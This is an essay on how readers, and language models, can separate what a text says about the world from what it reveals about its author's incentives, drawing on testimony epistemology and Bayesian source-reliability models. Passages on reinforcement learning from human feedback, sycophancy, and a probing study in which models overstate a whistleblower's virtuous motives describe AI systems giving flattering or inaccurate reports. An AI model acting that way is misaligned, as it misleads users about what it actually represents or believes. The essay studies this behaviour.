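# Can a learning system separate evidence about the world from evidence about a writer's incentives?

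## What does it mean to treat a text as evidence about its author?

A reader can reason from what a text says about the world, and also from the fact that somebody wrote it at a certain time, for certain readers and usually for a reason. Historians, courts and psychologists have long had ways of using this second kind of evidence without assuming that the text's claims are true. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that people wrote, so their builders face the same problem, and researchers have begun to study how well the models handle it.

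A company that sells a dietary supplement might write on its web page that the supplement improves sleep. This statement is a claim about the supplement. Publishing it is a communication act, and it is a fact that the company published it whether or not the supplement works. A reader can use the page to draw inferences about sleep and also about the company, such as that it wants customers who sleep badly, that it expects them to find the claim believable, and perhaps that its lawyers thought the wording was safe.

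Readers who confuse the two inferences can be too credulous, treating the company's claim as proof that the supplement works, or too cynical, treating its profit as proof that the supplement does nothing. A company with an excellent supplement would also profit, and would write the same sentence. The company's incentive, meaning what it gains if readers believe the claim whether or not it is true, explains why it wrote the sentence. That removes most of the sentence's force as evidence about sleep, but it isn't evidence that the supplement fails.

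The philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood illustrates this distinction with a detective story in *The Idea of History*. A blackmailer is stabbed at his desk, and the rector's daughter rushes in to confess. The village constable sees that she has neither the strength nor the knowledge of anatomy to have done it. A historian who only sorts statements into those to copy and those to discard, a practice Collingwood called "scissors-and-paste" history, would lose interest in her at that point. The constable instead asks why she is lying, decides that she is shielding her boyfriend, and infers that she suspects him. Her false confession is good evidence of what she believes.

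Once the constable has found out whom she suspects, he loses sight of who committed the murder. The young man is innocent. An inspector works out that the rector did it from glove buttons in a dustbin and paint on a jacket cuff. So even a perfect reading of the speaker can leave the original question unanswered, and someone still has to examine the physical evidence.

American courts draw the same line. Rule 801 of the rules of evidence, in the text that Indiana University publishes, defines hearsay as an out-of-court statement that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Suppose two other firms are in a lawsuit, and one offers the supplement page as evidence that the supplement improves sleep. The page is then hearsay. If the firm offers the same page only to show that the supplement company was already advertising to insomniacs by a certain date, the definition does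 not cover it.

### Ignorance, lies and selection

A source's reliability is how strongly its reports depend on the truth, and it can fail without any bad motive. Even a writer with a good name, Collingwood observed, may on one occasion have the facts wrong, misunderstand them, or wish to suppress or distort them. In the supplement case the differences are easy to see:

- The company may be ignorant. Forty customers wrote in to say they slept better, nobody compared them with people who took a dummy pill, and the owner sincerely believes the letters.
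- The company may be lying. It ran a proper trial, the trial found no effect, and the page claims one anyway.
- The company may be selecting. It ran five trials, one came out well, and the page describes that one accurately.

Each failure calls for a different check. Asking about motive will not expose the sincere owner, who would pass any test of honesty. Comparing the page with the company's own records would expose the liar. Selection is harder to detect by checking the page, because every sentence on it is true. The problem with such filtered evidence is the four trials that the page leaves out.

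Psychologists use the word "vigilance" for adjusting trust to a speaker's competence, intentions and incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of language models that act as agents, takes the idea from work by Sperber and colleagues in 2010 and describes it as a capacity to monitor other people's reliability and motivations. People do seem to have this capacity. The same study cites a finding by Critchley and Nicol that people judge scientific research less credible once they learn that private money paid for it. It is harder to tell whether they discount it by the right amount. Private funding may well affect which trials readers see, even though it doesn't change the numbers in a trial.

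### How far should one sentence move a reader?

Probability theory gives "the right amount" an exact meaning. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the supplement improves sleep. This starting figure is the prior. Written as odds it is 1 to 4. Now the reader finds the company's page. What matters is how much more probable the page is if the claim is true than if it is false, a number that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Say that 95 in 100 companies with a working supplement would publish such a sentence, and that 90 in 100 companies with a useless one would publish it too. (These numbers are invented.) The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. The rule for updating is a multiplication:

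new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 become 1.06 to 4. The resulting probability, called the posterior, is about 21%, one percentage point higher than before the reader saw the page.

The same words could instead come from a laboratory that has no stake in the result. This laboratory reports an improvement 80% of the time when a supplement works and 10% of the time when it does not. Its likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds become 8 to 4 and the posterior is 67%.

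The company's page is still useful evidence about the company. Suppose the reader thinks the company is equally likely to be marketing to insomniacs or to athletes. If 90 in 100 companies marketing to insomniacs would write that sentence, but only 3 in 100 of those marketing to athletes would, the ratio is 30 and the reader can be about 97% sure that this company is marketing to insomniacs. The same sentence has a ratio close to 1 for the claim it makes, so it is very weak evidence about whether that claim is true.

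The same arithmetic shows why the cynic is wrong to lower belief merely because the company profits. A ratio of 1 leaves belief at 20%. Belief should fall below 20% only if the ratio is less than 1, meaning that companies are more likely to write the sentence when it is false than when it is true. That might be so, perhaps because firms with real trial results cite them and only the others fall back on a vague promise. But the cynic would need to argue for this separately, since a profit motive alone doesn't establish it.

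A further difficulty is that most texts state conclusions without the likelihood ratios behind them. Salamon and Rayhawk illustrate this with a coin in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. Jane and James both start with a 20% suspicion that the coin is loaded, in which case it would land heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane ends up 65% sure that it is loaded and James 39% sure. Their combined evidence supports a probability of 83%, so the natural compromise, a figure between their two, would be too low. Jane must have seen five heads, which are about 7.5 times as likely with a loaded coin, and James four heads and a tail, which are about 2.5 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios gives about 19 to 1 in favour of a loaded coin, which raises the prior odds of 1 to 4 to a probability of 83%.

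A listener can do this only by knowing the priors Jane and James started with. The listener has to treat "65%" as a fact about Jane, produced by her prior and her coin flips together, and work back to the flips. Salamon and Rayhawk warn that the ratios multiply in this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If ten online shops paste the supplement company's sentence into their own listings, the copies add no further evidence.

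### How a language model learns from a text

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers begin by training it on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The usual penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual token, so the penalty is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is near 0.

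On the supplement page, "sleep" follows the words "our formula improves", and a model that gave "sleep" a high probability incurs a low penalty whether or not the formula works. The model could predict this one token equally well by storing the claim as a fact about the supplement or by storing the fact that sellers of such supplements tend to write this way.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that this method rewards an answer for its effect on the person judging it. The objection is serious here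 because the method puts the model in something like the supplement company's position, where a sentence succeeds when the reader likes it.

A model can encounter the supplement page in training or in context. In training, the page changes the parameters slightly, as do countless other documents, and the text itself is not kept. Its provenance, the record of who wrote it, where, when and for whom, survives only to the extent that the parameters encode it. In context, when a user pastes the page into a conversation or a search tool fetches it, the parameters stay the same, and the web address and "buy now" button can appear beside the claim while the model composes its answer. Success in one setting does not guarantee success in the other. A model might discount the page sensibly when a user shows it, yet have absorbed the content of ten thousand similar pages in training.

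### Epistemic hygiene

The term "epistemic hygiene" describes efforts to keep bad claims from spreading through the people who repeat them. Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) used it in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that started from a theory about cholera. Where the disease can spread through drinking water, it can spread even from patients too ill to leave their beds, so it evolves to become deadlier. Where the water is clean, it depends on patients who are well enough to move around, so it becomes milder. Salamon and Rayhawk asked whether some simple habit, like hand-washing, might favour accurate ideas over inaccurate ones in the same way, even when the people who pass the ideas on cannot tell which is which. They also asked readers for a less Orwellian term, but no alternative caught on. Sotala (2012), in *What epistemic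 hygiene norms should there be?*, credits the post with coining the phrase.

Salamon and Rayhawk considered several habits. They thought honesty was too vague, because sincerity doesn't make a carelessly formed opinion more likely to be true. Passing on only what one has checked oneself would stop many errors, but people would lose nearly everything they learn from one another. They were more hopeful about Rolf Nelson's suggestion to use "impressions" for views based on evidence one has verified oneself, and "beliefs" for views that also take in what other people think. That way nobody counts the same evidence twice as it passes around the group.

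The equivalent habit for a machine would be to keep each claim labeled with its source. Suppose a chatbot answers "yes, it improves sleep" based on the company's page, but does not mention the company. The user would probably have discounted that claim on a page with a "buy now" button, but now receives it from a source with no pills to sell. Worse, the user may post the answer online and a later model may train on the post, so that the claim looks like independent confirmation. The hygiene analogy fits models well in one respect, because a model cannot run a sleep trial but can label claims without knowing which are false, just as people can wash their hands without knowing whose carry germs.

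### Representing, learning, reporting

What a model would need for this is separation, an ability with three parts.

A model must first represent a claim separately from its author. It needs different representations for "the supplement improves sleep" and "the company claims that the supplement improves sleep", so that one can change without the other. Bengio and colleagues propose building this distinction into the training data by marking most ordinary sources as communication acts, a step they call contextualization. Ordinary text has no such marks, so models trained on it would have to learn the distinction themselves.

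The next step is to learn from the claim only as far as its author warrants. In the example above, that meant moving from 20% to 21% on the company's word and from 20% to 67% on the laboratory's. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026), a study of how language models reason about a speaker's intent, describes vigilance as the link between what a listener thinks of a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives and how far the speaker's words should change the listener's mind. A model could represent the company accurately and still fail at this step, just as a person can recognize an advertisement and still come away wanting the product.

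The last step is reporting the result. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) observes that writers on AI commonly equate honesty with saying what one believes. By that standard, a model that has accepted the company's claim and repeats it is honest, and its mistake was made earlier, in learning. A different model might correctly put the probability at 21% and still tell a hopeful customer that the pills work. AI researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to match a user's opinion at the expense of the truth. *Beyond Skepticism* counts it as a failure of vigilance, but it could equally be a failure of reporting, since the answer on the screen is the same either way.

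To tell the cases apart, someone has to look inside the model. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, did this for judgments about a whistleblower's motives. Models trained to be helpful and harmless rate a whistleblower as more benevolent and less malevolent than people do. To find where this difference arises, Wu and Shi compared the models' stated ratings with the output of linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents something. The probes and the ratings agreed for self-interest and intent to harm. The models rated these motives low because they represented them weakly. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the probes' estimates, so the models overstated these motives relative to how strongly they represented them internally.

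Wu and Shi also pushed the model's internal activity along a direction associated with malevolent motives, and both malevolent ratings rose to the human level. The rating for duty barely changed until the push was so strong that the other motives had overshot that level. A whistleblower's situation is very different from a supplement company's, and a linear probe detects only the signal along the direction it tests, so a model might hold information about self-interest in a form the probes missed. Still, self-interest is the motive a reader needs to notice on the supplement page. If a model represents it too faintly, training the model to be more candid will not help, because its answers would already reflect what it represents.

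## Should a hearer believe by default or check the speaker first?

Philosophers call anything one person learns from another's words "testimony", whether it is a statement in court or a remark about the weather. In *Testimony* (1992), C. A. J. Coady gave his own age and date of birth as examples, since he knew both only from what other people had told him.

The main dispute is about what a hearer needs before believing testimony. Reductionists think the hearer needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, and that this evidence must ultimately come from perception, memory and inference rather than more testimony. Anti-reductionists think the hearer may believe without such evidence, unless there is a reason for doubt. The two sides would mostly agree about the supplement company's page, because both count a seller's stake in the sale as a reason for doubt. They disagree about cases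 where the hearer knows nothing about the speaker.

### Hume's witnesses

The reductionist case goes back to Hume's *Of Miracles* (1748). He argued that only experience can teach us that testimony tends to match the facts. We believe witnesses only "because we are accustomed to find a conformity between" what they say and what is true. If experience had shown that people have poor memories, no inclination to truth and no shame when caught lying, we would never believe them. So a hearer should treat a report like any other sign and ask how often reports of its kind have turned out true. Hume thought a hearer should be suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, when they hesitate or insist too strongly, and when they "have an interest in what they affirm".

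His best example is about country gossip rather than miracles. He says that when two young people of equal rank meet twice in a country town, the whole neighbourhood says they will marry. Everybody knows that people enjoy being first with such news, so sensible people ignore it until they have better evidence. The rumour is good evidence of what the neighbours enjoy, but it would spread about as easily without an engagement as with one, so its likelihood ratio for an engagement is close to 1.

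Hume argues that a hearer should believe an astonishing report only if it would be a greater miracle for the witness to be lying or mistaken than for the event to have happened. He saw that anyone who weighs reports against personal experience in this way will sometimes reject truths that lie outside it. He mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first accounts of frost, and says that the prince "reasoned justly", although the accounts were true.

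### Coady's circle

Hume writes that a dead man's return to life "has never been observed, in any age or country". He knew what people in other ages and countries had observed only through their reports. Coady uses this to challenge Hume's attempt to support testimony with experience. If "experience" includes other people's experience, it already depends on testimony, and if it means only Hume's own, he had far too little of it to support testimony.

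The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the resulting argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a hearer may believe testimony only with evidence that testimony is generally reliable.
2. That evidence can't itself be testimony, or the hearer would be assuming the very thing in question.
3. So the hearer must personally compare a large sample of reports with the facts.
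4. Almost nobody has the time or resources to do this for history, medicine or biology.
5. The obvious shortcut is to check speakers against each other. The hearer checks Alice by asking Bill, and Bill by asking Carly. To check Carly, the hearer must either go back to Alice or Bill, which is a circle, or go on to Donald, and then someone must check Donald.
6. So if the supposition in step 1 is right, people are hardly ever justified in believing what others tell them. Coady thought this absurd and rejected the supposition.

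Coady also argued from language that a hearer can't begin the survey in step 3 without understanding the reports, and that words could hardly have acquired shared meanings unless people mostly used them to say true things. If speakers said "it's raining" at random, no child could learn what it meant. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) traces this argument to the philosophers David Lewis and Donald Davidson, and explains that it would justify trust without relying on anyone's track record. But the argument falls well short of establishing a right to believe any given speaker. People can learn what "improves sleep" means from ordinary conversation, so the phrase could keep its meaning even if every supplement company used it falsely.

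The reductionist reply is to stop trying to justify testimony in general. Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), attacks the thesis that a hearer has "the epistemic right to assume, without evidence, that the speaker is trustworthy". She also thinks it is a mistake to ask whether testimony as a whole is reliable. Your friends are probably excellent sources on which music they like and much worse ones on politics. A hearer needs reason to trust this speaker on this topic now, and can get it without circular reasoning. If a friend tells you he has a new puppy, you can go and see it. After enough checks like this, you have a track record for him that doesn't depend on anyone else's testimony.

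This escapes the argument as Coady stated it, but it is still a lot to require of people. A three-year-old has not checked her parents' record and seems perfectly justified in believing them. Fricker later exempted children who are still developing and required reasons only of adults. But an adult judging a stranger relies on beliefs about the world that she acquired largely as a child, without checking, so some of the circularity returns.

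Another case is a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel. He knows nothing about the passer-by, yet most of us would say he may believe the answer. The philosopher Tim Kenyon replies that the hearer can still draw on the context. I think this is the better of the two replies, though it needs spelling out. Hardly anyone gains by misdirecting a tourist, and the traveller can know this about people in general without knowing anything about this person.

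A language model that trains only on text is worse off than the child or the traveller because it can't go and look at the puppy. It can only compare what Alice, Bill and Carly wrote.

### Trust as the starting point

Thomas Reid, in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), gave the classic defence of default trust. He thought God gave people a disposition to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a matching disposition to believe what others say, the principle of credulity. His best argument was that children obviously believe nearly everything they are told, and experience teaches them restraint. If belief in testimony came from experience, as Hume held, it would instead be weakest in the very young and grow with age.

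Later research on children supports him only in part. In studies that Sperber and colleagues review, 16-month-olds notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds often contradict statements they think are false. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds prefer a kind speaker's testimony to a mean one's, but that children did not infer that a known liar's statement was false until they were four.

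Tyler Burge gave default trust its modern form in "Content Preservation" (1993). His Acceptance Principle gives a hearer the right to "accept as true something that is presented as true and that is intelligible", unless there are stronger reasons not to. In Burge's analogy, someone halfway through a long proof can rely on the earlier lines without first proving that her memory works, because memory only preserves those lines and their original justification still holds. Burge thinks language carries content between people in much the same way. He adds that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that reason's function is to reach truth, so a hearer may presume the message is true before knowing anything about the speaker. Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, therefore reads the argument as teleological, meaning that it depends on what reason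 is for.

Unlike a person's memory, a speaker often has something to gain from being believed. A hearer wants true and relevant information, while a speaker wants to produce some effect in the hearer. Sperber and colleagues point out that the best way to do that is to say whatever will produce the effect, true or not. A perfectly rational speaker may therefore lie, and the fact that a message is intelligible does not protect the hearer from being deceived.

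Language also does more than carry content from one person to another, as Bezuidenhout (1998) argued against Burge in *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Taken literally, this is true of almost everyone. Andy has to work out that Barbara means Joan can easily afford champagne, and he does so by asking himself what reply to his objection would be worth making.

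Opponents of default trust mostly object that it permits gullibility. Elizabeth Fricker gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In Jennifer Lackey's example, you see aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. You know nothing about how truthful aliens are, so you have no evidence against the report. Burge's principle seems to allow you to believe it, but doing so looks irrational. Some anti-reductionists respond that the hearer must also watch for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. This requirement is sensible, but it makes their position much less distinctive.

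In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey argues that both the hearer and the speaker must meet a requirement. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must actually be reliable. The alien notebook case fails the first requirement because the hearer has no positive reasons at all. A case where a skilled fraud deceives a careful hearer fails the second. Lackey hopes that young children can meet this weaker requirement on hearers.

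The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two of Lackey's cases that bear on how to separate a claim from its author. In the first, Stella, a creationist who teaches biology, has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, though she doesn't believe it. Lackey thinks the pupils come to know this from her. If so, a hearer who asked only whether Stella believed her own claim would reject a good source, because what she says in class depends on the textbooks and not on her convictions. In the second, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says, including Kevin's truthful statement that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn's belief is true and comes from someone who knows, but Lackey denies that Quinn knows it, because he would have believed Kevin even with massive evidence that Kevin was lying.

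A difficulty for her view is that the hearer cannot see whether the speaker has done their part. Two websites might look equally respectable while one reports real trials and the other invents them. A reader who believes both has the same reasons each time, but on her view only one of the beliefs is justified. That may be the correct account of justification, but it doesn't help the reader choose between the websites.

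### Being told something

All of these positions let a hearer treat an utterance as evidence about the world, and Richard Moran thinks they miss something as a result. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), he separates believing a speaker from believing a statement. If you accept what a notorious liar says because you have seen the proof yourself, you believe the statement without believing the liar.

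Moran's main argument compares speech with ordinary evidence. If a detective learns that someone planted a footprint under a window to lead him to a certain conclusion, the footprint becomes nearly worthless as evidence of a burglar. Speakers, too, always produce their words on purpose, to get someone to believe something. If an utterance were merely evidence, its being deliberate should also count against it, but we don't normally react that way. When a friend tells you the shop closes early, her meaning you to believe it is no reason for suspicion.

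Moran concludes that telling provides a different kind of reason from evidence. A fingerprint is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it, but an assurance has to be given deliberately. When a speaker tells you something, she freely takes responsibility for its truth, much as someone who makes a promise takes responsibility for keeping it. If what she told you is false, you have what Moran calls a "right of complaint" against her.

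Edward Craig drew a related distinction in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), between an informant and a source of information. Miranda Fricker, in *Group Testimony?*, illustrates it with a friend who comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose. You can tell that the afternoon was sunny from his nose, or from overhearing him complain to a companion that he forgot the sun cream. In both cases he is a source of information, like a barometer, even though in the second he is speaking. He becomes your informant only when he tells *you*. Craig thought that in such exchanges people treat each other "as subjects with a common purpose".

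Relying on someone's habits differs from trusting their word, as an example that Miranda Fricker takes from Annette Baier shows. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have inconvenienced them, but if a neighbour had asked him the time and he had lied for fun, he would have betrayed her trust.

Lackey objects to all this with a case about an eavesdropper. Ben tells Kate that their boss is having an affair, and Earl secretly listens. Kate and Earl know the same things about Ben and are equally good judges of what people say. Ben gave his assurance only to Kate, yet it is hard to see why her belief should be better supported than Earl's. Lackey turns this into a dilemma. An assurance from an untrustworthy speaker gives the hearer no reason to believe anything, and if the speaker is trustworthy, the hearer's reason to believe comes from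 that trustworthiness rather than from the assurance.

Miranda Fricker defends Moran but agrees that Kate and Earl may have equally strong grounds, and that assurances don't help a hearer who is already in doubt. For example, a dentist who starts up the drill and then says "I really am a qualified dentist, you know" does not reassure a doubtful patient. Fricker maintains that Kate's reason is still different in kind from Earl's, because Kate has let Ben take responsibility for her belief and can hold him to it. She adds that the threat of blame helps to keep speakers truthful. That seems right, but a reductionist can accept it too. Hume listed shame at being caught in a falsehood among the reasons why human testimony deserves any confidence.

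This suggests a learner that treated all text as evidence about authors would lose little accuracy by ignoring assurances, since Earl does as well as Kate without being addressed. A language model in training is in Earl's position with nearly everything it reads, because the authors were writing to somebody else.

A learning system could lose something more important if it ignored arguments. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that someone who presents a proof wants the audience to accept the conclusion because of the premises, not on her word. A learner that recorded only "this mathematician claims the theorem" and then looked up her record would have discarded the best evidence on the page. Sperber and colleagues mention an even simpler case, a person who says in French that he can say a few words in French. Saying it in French shows that he can, whether or not he is honest.

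The learner could also draw conclusions only about the author, as Collingwood's constable did. If Andy doesn't believe that Joan can afford champagne, he learns from Barbara's remark only what Barbara thinks. To learn about the world too, the learner needs to know roughly how reliable each author is, and Coady's argument shows how hard that is to find out without believing somebody first.

Moran's point matters again when a chatbot repeats the supplement company's claim without naming the company, because a disappointed customer no longer knows who took responsibility for the claim.

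### Checking all the time

Sperber and colleagues think belief and checking happen in parallel, whereas reductionists and anti-reductionists both tend to treat them as separate stages and argue about which comes first. They propose that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance". These mechanisms evolved along with communication, they argue, because a listener who could not limit the damage from liars would have done better not to listen.

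They write, "We could not be mutually trustful unless we were mutually vigilant," and compare this to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also watch where they are going, mostly without noticing that we do. We watch lightly enough that it doesn't spoil the walk, and more closely when someone ahead is staggering.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues found evidence that people automatically accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards, with extra effort. They showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Sometimes they distracted the participants during the signal. Participants who were distracted during a FALSE signal tended to remember the sentence as true, as Gilbert had predicted. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason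 to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson and colleagues (2005) ran similar experiments with sentences that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

Hearers can be vigilant all the time only if vigilance takes little effort. Part of the task is to check the source, who must be both competent and well disposed towards the hearer. This varies with the occasion. You might generally trust a friend about Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". The other part is to check the content. Sperber and colleagues suggest that this takes almost no extra effort, because a hearer has to call up related beliefs to understand a remark, and any conflict with those beliefs then shows up. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't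 a doctor, and you give up whichever belief you hold less firmly.

*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) uses research on lie detection to argue, against Elizabeth Fricker, that hearers who monitor speakers for trustworthiness do no better than hearers who trust blindly. In an invented example where 90 of every 100 statements are true, a hearer who believes everything is right 90 times. A hearer who catches six lies in ten, but also rejects one truth in ten, is right only 87 times. If only half the statements are true, as may be the case with sellers' claims, the first hearer is right 50 times in 100 and the second 75. So a weak check can be worth having, but only for a hearer who can tell which kind of setting she is in.

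Sperber and colleagues accept that people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's non-verbal behaviour. Even trained people find it hard, including when the liars are three years old. But the reader of the supplement page can discount the claim without seeing the owner's face, because the page has a "buy now" button. Sperber and colleagues also say the field most needs research on how people adjust trust to the situation and the topic, which suggests that the evidence for the most useful kind of vigilance was thin when they wrote.

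Some low-effort checks of a speaker may also measure the wrong thing. Willis and Todorov (2006) showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second and asked how trustworthy each person was. The ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This suggests that people judge trustworthiness quickly and that more time changes the judgment little, but it doesn't show that the judgment is accurate.

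The evolutionary argument also has a gap. Sperber and colleagues infer from how much humans communicate that people must calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from listening. But people would also benefit from listening if most speakers were honest for some other reason, such as affection or habit. They answer that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant. This is plausible, though they present the paper as a research programme, not a detailed defence of each claim.

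The check on content has the same weakness as Hume's rule. It compares a claim with what the hearer already believes, so it would have led the prince who had never seen ice to reject true reports of it, and it accepts falsehoods that fit the hearer's beliefs. A speaker can also take advantage of it. In another of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Barbara wants Andy to believe that their friend Steve has a girlfriend. Andy has just said he doubts it, so instead of contradicting him, she remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately and lets Andy reach the conclusion himself. Barbara is sincere, and the visits are real evidence. But someone who knew that Steve went to New York for dental treatment could mislead Andy with the same true remark, and checking its content would give Andy no reason to reject it.

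## How should a report change belief when the source may be unreliable?

The prince who heard about frost had to judge from one report both whether water can turn solid and whether the person telling him so was a good source. He was sure of neither, and each answer depended partly on the other. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) worked out how much both judgments should change when the source is a faulty measuring instrument. Their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) applies the same model to witnesses.

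### Two updates from one report

The model needs three numbers:

- *h* is the probability, before the report, that the claim is true.
- *r* is the probability that the source is reliable. In this model that means perfect: a reliable source asserts the claim if it is true and denies it if it is false.
- *a* is the probability that an unreliable source asserts the claim. Such a source ignores the truth, so *a* is the same whether the claim is true or false.

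Another assumption of the model is that *h* and *r* are independent at the start, so before the source speaks, learning that it is reliable would not change the hearer's confidence in the claim.

If the claim is true, the hearer will hear it with probability *r* + *a*(1 − *r*), because a reliable source is certain to assert it and an unreliable one might. If the claim is false, only an unreliable source would assert it, and the probability is *a*(1 − *r*). Weighting these by *h* and 1 − *h* and adding them gives *hr* + *a*(1 − *r*), the overall probability of hearing the claim. Bayes' rule then asks what share of this total comes from cases where the claim is true:

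new belief in the claim = *h*(*r* + *a*(1 − *r*)) / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

The share that comes from reliable sources is smaller, since they speak up only when the claim is true:

new trust in the source = *hr* / (*hr* + *a*(1 − *r*))

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, its source has a 50% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true (*a* = 0.5). In 1,000 such cases, the claim is true in 100. Reliable sources assert it in all 50 of their true cases, and unreliable sources assert it in 25 of theirs. In the 900 false cases, reliable sources never assert it, while unreliable sources assert it in 225 of their 450. The hearer therefore receives 300 reports, of which 75 are true and 50 come from reliable sources. Hearing the claim raises belief in it from 10% to 25% and lowers trust in the source from 50% to about 17%.

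If the source would probably have said it anyway (*a* = 0.9), belief rises only to 19% and trust falls to 10%.

An improbable claim lowers trust in its source because a reliable source rarely has reason to make one. If a reliable source asserts the claim with probability *h* and an unreliable source asserts it with probability *a*, the likelihood ratio for reliability is *h*/*a*. With *h* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.5, the ratio is one fifth, so even odds that the source is reliable become 1 to 5.

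The updates to trust in the source and to belief in the claim both start from the original figures. A hearer who first cut trust to 17%, and then used that lower figure to judge the same report, would count the claim's improbability twice and put its probability at 13% instead of 25%.

The model also fits the supplement company. With *r* = 0.05 and *a* ≈ 0.95, the company's page is 95% probable if the product works and 90% probable if it doesn't. Belief rises from 20% to 21%, as before, and trust in the company falls from 5% to about 1%. For the disinterested laboratory, *r* = 0.7 and *a* = 1/3. Its report raises belief to 67%, but trust in the laboratory still falls from 70% to 58% because it reported something that was unlikely beforehand.

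### Unlikely claims that cost a source nothing

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, shows that an improbable statement need not lower trust in the speaker. Suppose a witness who tells the truth 75% of the time announces that ticket 1 won a fair lottery with 100 tickets. Ticket 1 had a 1% chance of winning, but so did every other ticket, and a witness who was making up a number would be no more likely to pick 1 than any other. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, *h* and *a* are both 1 in 100, so their ratio is 1. Trust in the witness therefore stays at 75%, and the probability that ticket 1 won rises from 1% to 75%.

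A witness loses credibility by making a claim that is unlikely compared with the other things the witness might have said. McGrew's example is a neighbour called June out walking a collie called Daisy. The details make this improbable, but no more so than June walking a Pekingese called Ralph. A claim that June was walking an elephant called Daisy would make the witness less credible, because it is far less likely than either of these.

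An incentive changes the calculation by making one false report more attractive than the others. In another of McGrew's lotteries, the announcer's brother holds ticket 1 and has threatened to harm her unless she names it. She has scruples and fears the law, so her overall chance of telling the truth is still about 75%. McGrew assumes that if his ticket has lost and she reports falsely, she names his ticket 40% of the time. If she announces ticket 1, the probability that she is telling the truth, and so that ticket 1 won, falls to 8%. If she announces ticket 2, against her own interest, the probability that ticket 2 won is 83%.

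McGrew objects that Bovens and Hartmann can't represent such a witness properly. Nobody is perfectly reliable, and unreliable people don't choose their words at random. They misremember, or they lie in a particular direction. The single number *a* has to represent both the witness's character and the number of available stories. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, defend the model as the least a hearer can assume about a stranger. For one report on a yes-or-no question, the simplification loses nothing about the claim, because some choice of *r* and *a* reproduces any pair of likelihoods in which the source is more likely to assert the claim when it is true. Further reports cause problems. If a source asserts a claim, denies it, then asserts it again, it can't be perfect, so in the model trust drops to zero and belief returns to where it began, even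 though a decent but fallible witness would deserve some trust.

### Sources that are systematically wrong

Erik Olsson's model, which Merdes and colleagues compare with Bovens and Hartmann's, allows for every degree of reliability. Here *x* is the probability that the source's report matches the truth. A value of 1 means always right, 0.5 means no better than a coin, and 0 means always wrong. The hearer doesn't know *x*, and spreads belief over all its possible values. If *M* is the average of that spread, then after the source asserts the claim,

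new belief = *Mh* / (*Mh* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *h*))

The hearer also multiplies the weight on each possible *x* by the probability of the report given that *x*, which is *xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*), and then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

In Olsson's model, an assertion lowers belief in the claim when *M* is below 0.5. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a used-car dealer who says that one car is better than another, which a listener might take as a reason to prefer the other. Bovens and Hartmann's basic model can't represent this, because its worst source is uninformative. Olsson's model can represent a cynic who takes a supplement company's praise as a sign that the pills don't work, but it doesn't show that the cynic is right.

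Merdes and colleagues point out a problem with how researchers apply Olsson's model. Researchers usually update belief and trust after each report, then treat the two results as unrelated when the next report arrives. But the first report makes them related, because the source is probably good if the claim is true and probably bad if it is false.

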